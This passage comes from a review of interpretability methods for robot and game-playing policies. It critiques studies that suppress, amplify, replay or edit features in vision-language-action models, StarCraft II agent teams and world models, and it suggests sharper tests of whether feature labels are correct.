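In OpenVLA, timing helped identify features that matter, since removing features aligned with events did much more damage than removing the most active ones. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from working. Jin and colleagues interpret this as "broad causal sensitivity rather than event-specific selectivity". Because so many features have this effect, the robot's failure when one is removed is not evidence that the feature is specifically tied to grasping or any other event.

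Part of the damage comes from the size of the change, since zeroing a strongly active feature alters the activations more than zeroing a weak one. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues reduced the top event-aligned feature in layer 17 of the action expert by 40 percent, which lowered success from 99 to 77 percent. Equally large changes along directions drawn from a random set lowered it to 89 percent. The feature therefore matters more than an arbitrary direction, though the random changes still caused a drop almost half as large.

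Jin and colleagues also checked whether a feature matters most for the task in which they found it. Suppressing 30 top features in OpenVLA lowered success by 17.8 percentage points on the tasks where they were found and by 17.3 points on others. In the action expert, weaker suppression lowered success by 24.0 points on the original tasks and 26.9 points on others. Jin and colleagues suggest that the features contribute to movements common to many tasks, such as reaching and grasping. A real "grasp" feature would produce this pattern, but so would a feature that keeps the arm steady. To tell them apart, a researcher could suppress the feature only while the robot is grasping, then only while it is carrying, and record which movement goes wrong.

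Amplifying a feature can also change a movement without causing failure. When Jin and colleagues multiplied each of two features in the action expert by 1.5, the policy lifted a bowl 6.1 and 7.2 cm higher than usual, respectively, and every attempt succeeded. The first was one of the randomly chosen features, so a feature can control height without a high event score. Another AI model wrote the study's descriptions, which apply to the events and not to the features. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of the individual features remains unclear.

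### Replaying one task during another

A feature named "bowl" might represent the bowl itself or the place where the bowl stood during training. To tell these apart, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's activations as it completed one task, then copied them into the policy at every step of another task with a different scene and instruction. They reasoned that the policy should adapt to the new scene if the activations encoded a concept of the task, but repeat the old path if they were tied to coordinates.

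When layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert were overwritten with activations recorded during another task, the robot's actions resembled the recorded task more than the current one 99.6 percent of the time, over 1,968 episodes. The robot completed the current task in only 2.6 percent of episodes. The resemblance figure was similar for X-VLA (99.8 percent) and a later version of OpenVLA (96.4 percent), but close to an even split for GR00T N1.5 (57.0 percent) and SmolVLA (52.1 percent). The resemblance figures exclude steps where the robot's action was about equally similar to both tasks, which made up 60 percent of X-VLA's steps.

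They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real robot arm. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts with one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the roles reversed. A random change of the same size caused the switch in only one of 48 attempts. When the researchers moved the recorded object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts, and closed on nothing or picked up whatever was there.

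Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that the policy uses "coordinate-bound motor programs", and that this explains why such robots fail when someone moves an object slightly. The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Overwriting layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, for every part of the action at every step leaves almost nothing that could adapt the movement to the new scene. We would therefore expect the robot to follow the old path, just as copying all 64 activations of the Pong network's last dense layer reproduces its action logits. The experiment does show that these late activations specify a movement, and that activations from an old recording contain no information about an object's new position.

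Without the injected activations, the arm went to the moved object, so the result doesn't show that the intact policy ignores the object's position. A more informative test would copy activations only from an earlier layer, so that the rest of the network could combine them with the new scene. Grant, Zhao and Wang came closer to this test by editing the activations at the positions of a missing instruction. In four of five policies, the edit restored the choice of goal, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not.

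They also used sparse autoencoders, and counted a feature as a mechanism only if it caused the same effect when they intervened on it in rollouts. This rules out features that merely correlate with behaviour. But they chose features for a concept by comparing activity in tasks with and without it, so a feature labelled "bowl" could respond to a plate that usually appears beside the bowl. That feature could still meet the criterion if suppressing it stopped the robot from picking up the bowl, so meeting the criterion doesn't show that a feature's label is correct.

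### An enemy concept in a team of agents

Naming is harder when several policies act together. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, trained teams of agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft II, where each agent sees only its surroundings. Every agent has a fixed number of internal concepts, without names, and uses them to estimate the value of its possible actions. For each concept, the network computes a presence score p between 0 and 1 and combines two lists of numbers:

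concept = p × (active version) + (1 − p) × (inactive version)

After training, Sun and colleagues linked the concepts to parts of the agent's observation, such as a particular ally or enemy. They used a decoder that had learned to reconstruct the observation from the concepts, and measured how sensitive each part of the reconstruction was to a change in each concept. They then assigned each part its own concept, choosing the set of pairings with the highest total sensitivity.

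Choosing the matching with the highest total sensitivity can produce misleading names. Suppose concept 1 has a sensitivity of 10 for enemy A and 9 for enemy B, and concept 2 has 8 and 2. Matching concept 1 with A and concept 2 with B gives a total of 12, while the reverse gives 17. The procedure would therefore name concept 1 "enemy B", even though concept 1 has a larger effect on the reconstruction of enemy A. The sensitivities also describe how the decoder uses a concept, and the agent may use it differently.

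Sun and colleagues associate concept 9 with a specific enemy. In one battle, it rose sharply as the team began a counter-attack. Based on that timing, the concept could mean "this enemy is the target", but it could also mean "attack now" or "the team is close together".

Holding a concept's presence score constant would test whether the team depends on that concept. Suppose that holding the score for an "enemy" concept at 0 cut a team's win rate from 1.00 to 0.10, and holding it at 1 cut the rate to 0.20. Either result would be strong evidence that the agents use the concept, and together they would suggest that the score has to change during the battle. But we would expect the same losses if the concept meant "attack now", because teams tend to lose if their agents never attack or never retreat. The constant score could also put the network into states it never normally reaches.

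The win rate is too coarse to confirm the name. If the concept represents one enemy, setting its score to 0 should make the agents neglect that enemy while they continue to fight the others. Setting it to 1 might make them pursue that enemy even when another is a better target. If the concept instead means "attack now", changing its score should affect their behaviour towards every enemy. Researchers would need to record which enemies the agents attack, and repeat the test with the enemies in different positions.

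### Scoring an edit after it stops

Some networks produce images that show the consequences of an edit, which makes its meaning easier to check. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited world models, which predict the next images of a game and use those predictions to make later ones. They changed an activation during one prediction and let the model continue for eight more. The edited and unedited runs had the same actions and random noise.

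The score depends on the game. In CoinRun it measures whether the terrain is in the right places, and in a pole-balancing task it measures how well the predicted cart and pole overlap the real ones. Yao and colleagues defined two measures of improvement:

- Immediate semantic gain is the edited prediction's score minus the unedited prediction's score at the moment of the edit.
- Sustained semantic gain is the average of that difference over the eight later predictions.

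In one CoinRun example, replacing an activation with the value it takes when the model sees the real image raised terrain accuracy on the first image from 72.2 to 96.4 percent, a gain of 24.2 points. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 percent with the edit and 61.3 percent without it, so the gain had shrunk to 8.7 points. Checking only the first image would have led a researcher to overestimate the lasting effect.

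This kind of replacement produced a positive sustained gain in all nine combinations of three models and three games. The result shows that the activations can carry a useful correction, but the replacement changes too much at once to identify a feature for terrain.

Another method tests a named direction more directly by calculating the change in activations that would correct a probe's reading of a property. If the model uses what the probe reads, this change should improve the image. The immediate gain was above one point in only one of the nine combinations. Yao and colleagues limited the size of the edits, which may explain some of the weak results. Still, directions that predicted π0.5's movements well were also poor at producing them.

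### Which semantic tests the studies ran

The five studies all use words for meaning, such as "concept", "event" or "semantic", but they tested different claims:

| Study | Where the label came from | Evidence about the label | Evidence about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | A fixed list of concepts | Precision and recall in new episodes; objects compared with image positions | Clamping single features, with a predicted direction |
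| Jin and colleagues | Descriptions of events, not features | Timing around events; effects on other tasks | Suppressing and amplifying single features |
| Grant, Zhao and Wang | Differences in activity between tasks | An object moved away from its recorded position | Replaying whole layers |
| Sun and colleagues | Sensitivity of a reconstructed observation | Timing of a concept during a battle | Retraining teams without parts of the system |
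| Yao and colleagues | A measured property of the predicted image | Whether that property improved | One edit, followed for eight predictions |

Ahmed and colleagues provide the best evidence for names of individual features, because they tested the names on new episodes and used clamping, whose results could conflict with the names, as they did in π0.5. Grant, Zhao and Wang most clearly separated an object from its usual place, but they applied the test to whole layers rather than individual features.

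Researchers could combine the two approaches on a feature named "bowl grasped". They would record its activation when the gripper holds the bowl, when it holds a cup of the same width, and when it closes on nothing. If the feature responds only to the bowl, they could raise its activation while the gripper is empty. If the policy uses the feature as its name suggests, the robot should stop trying to grasp the bowl and start moving towards the plate.
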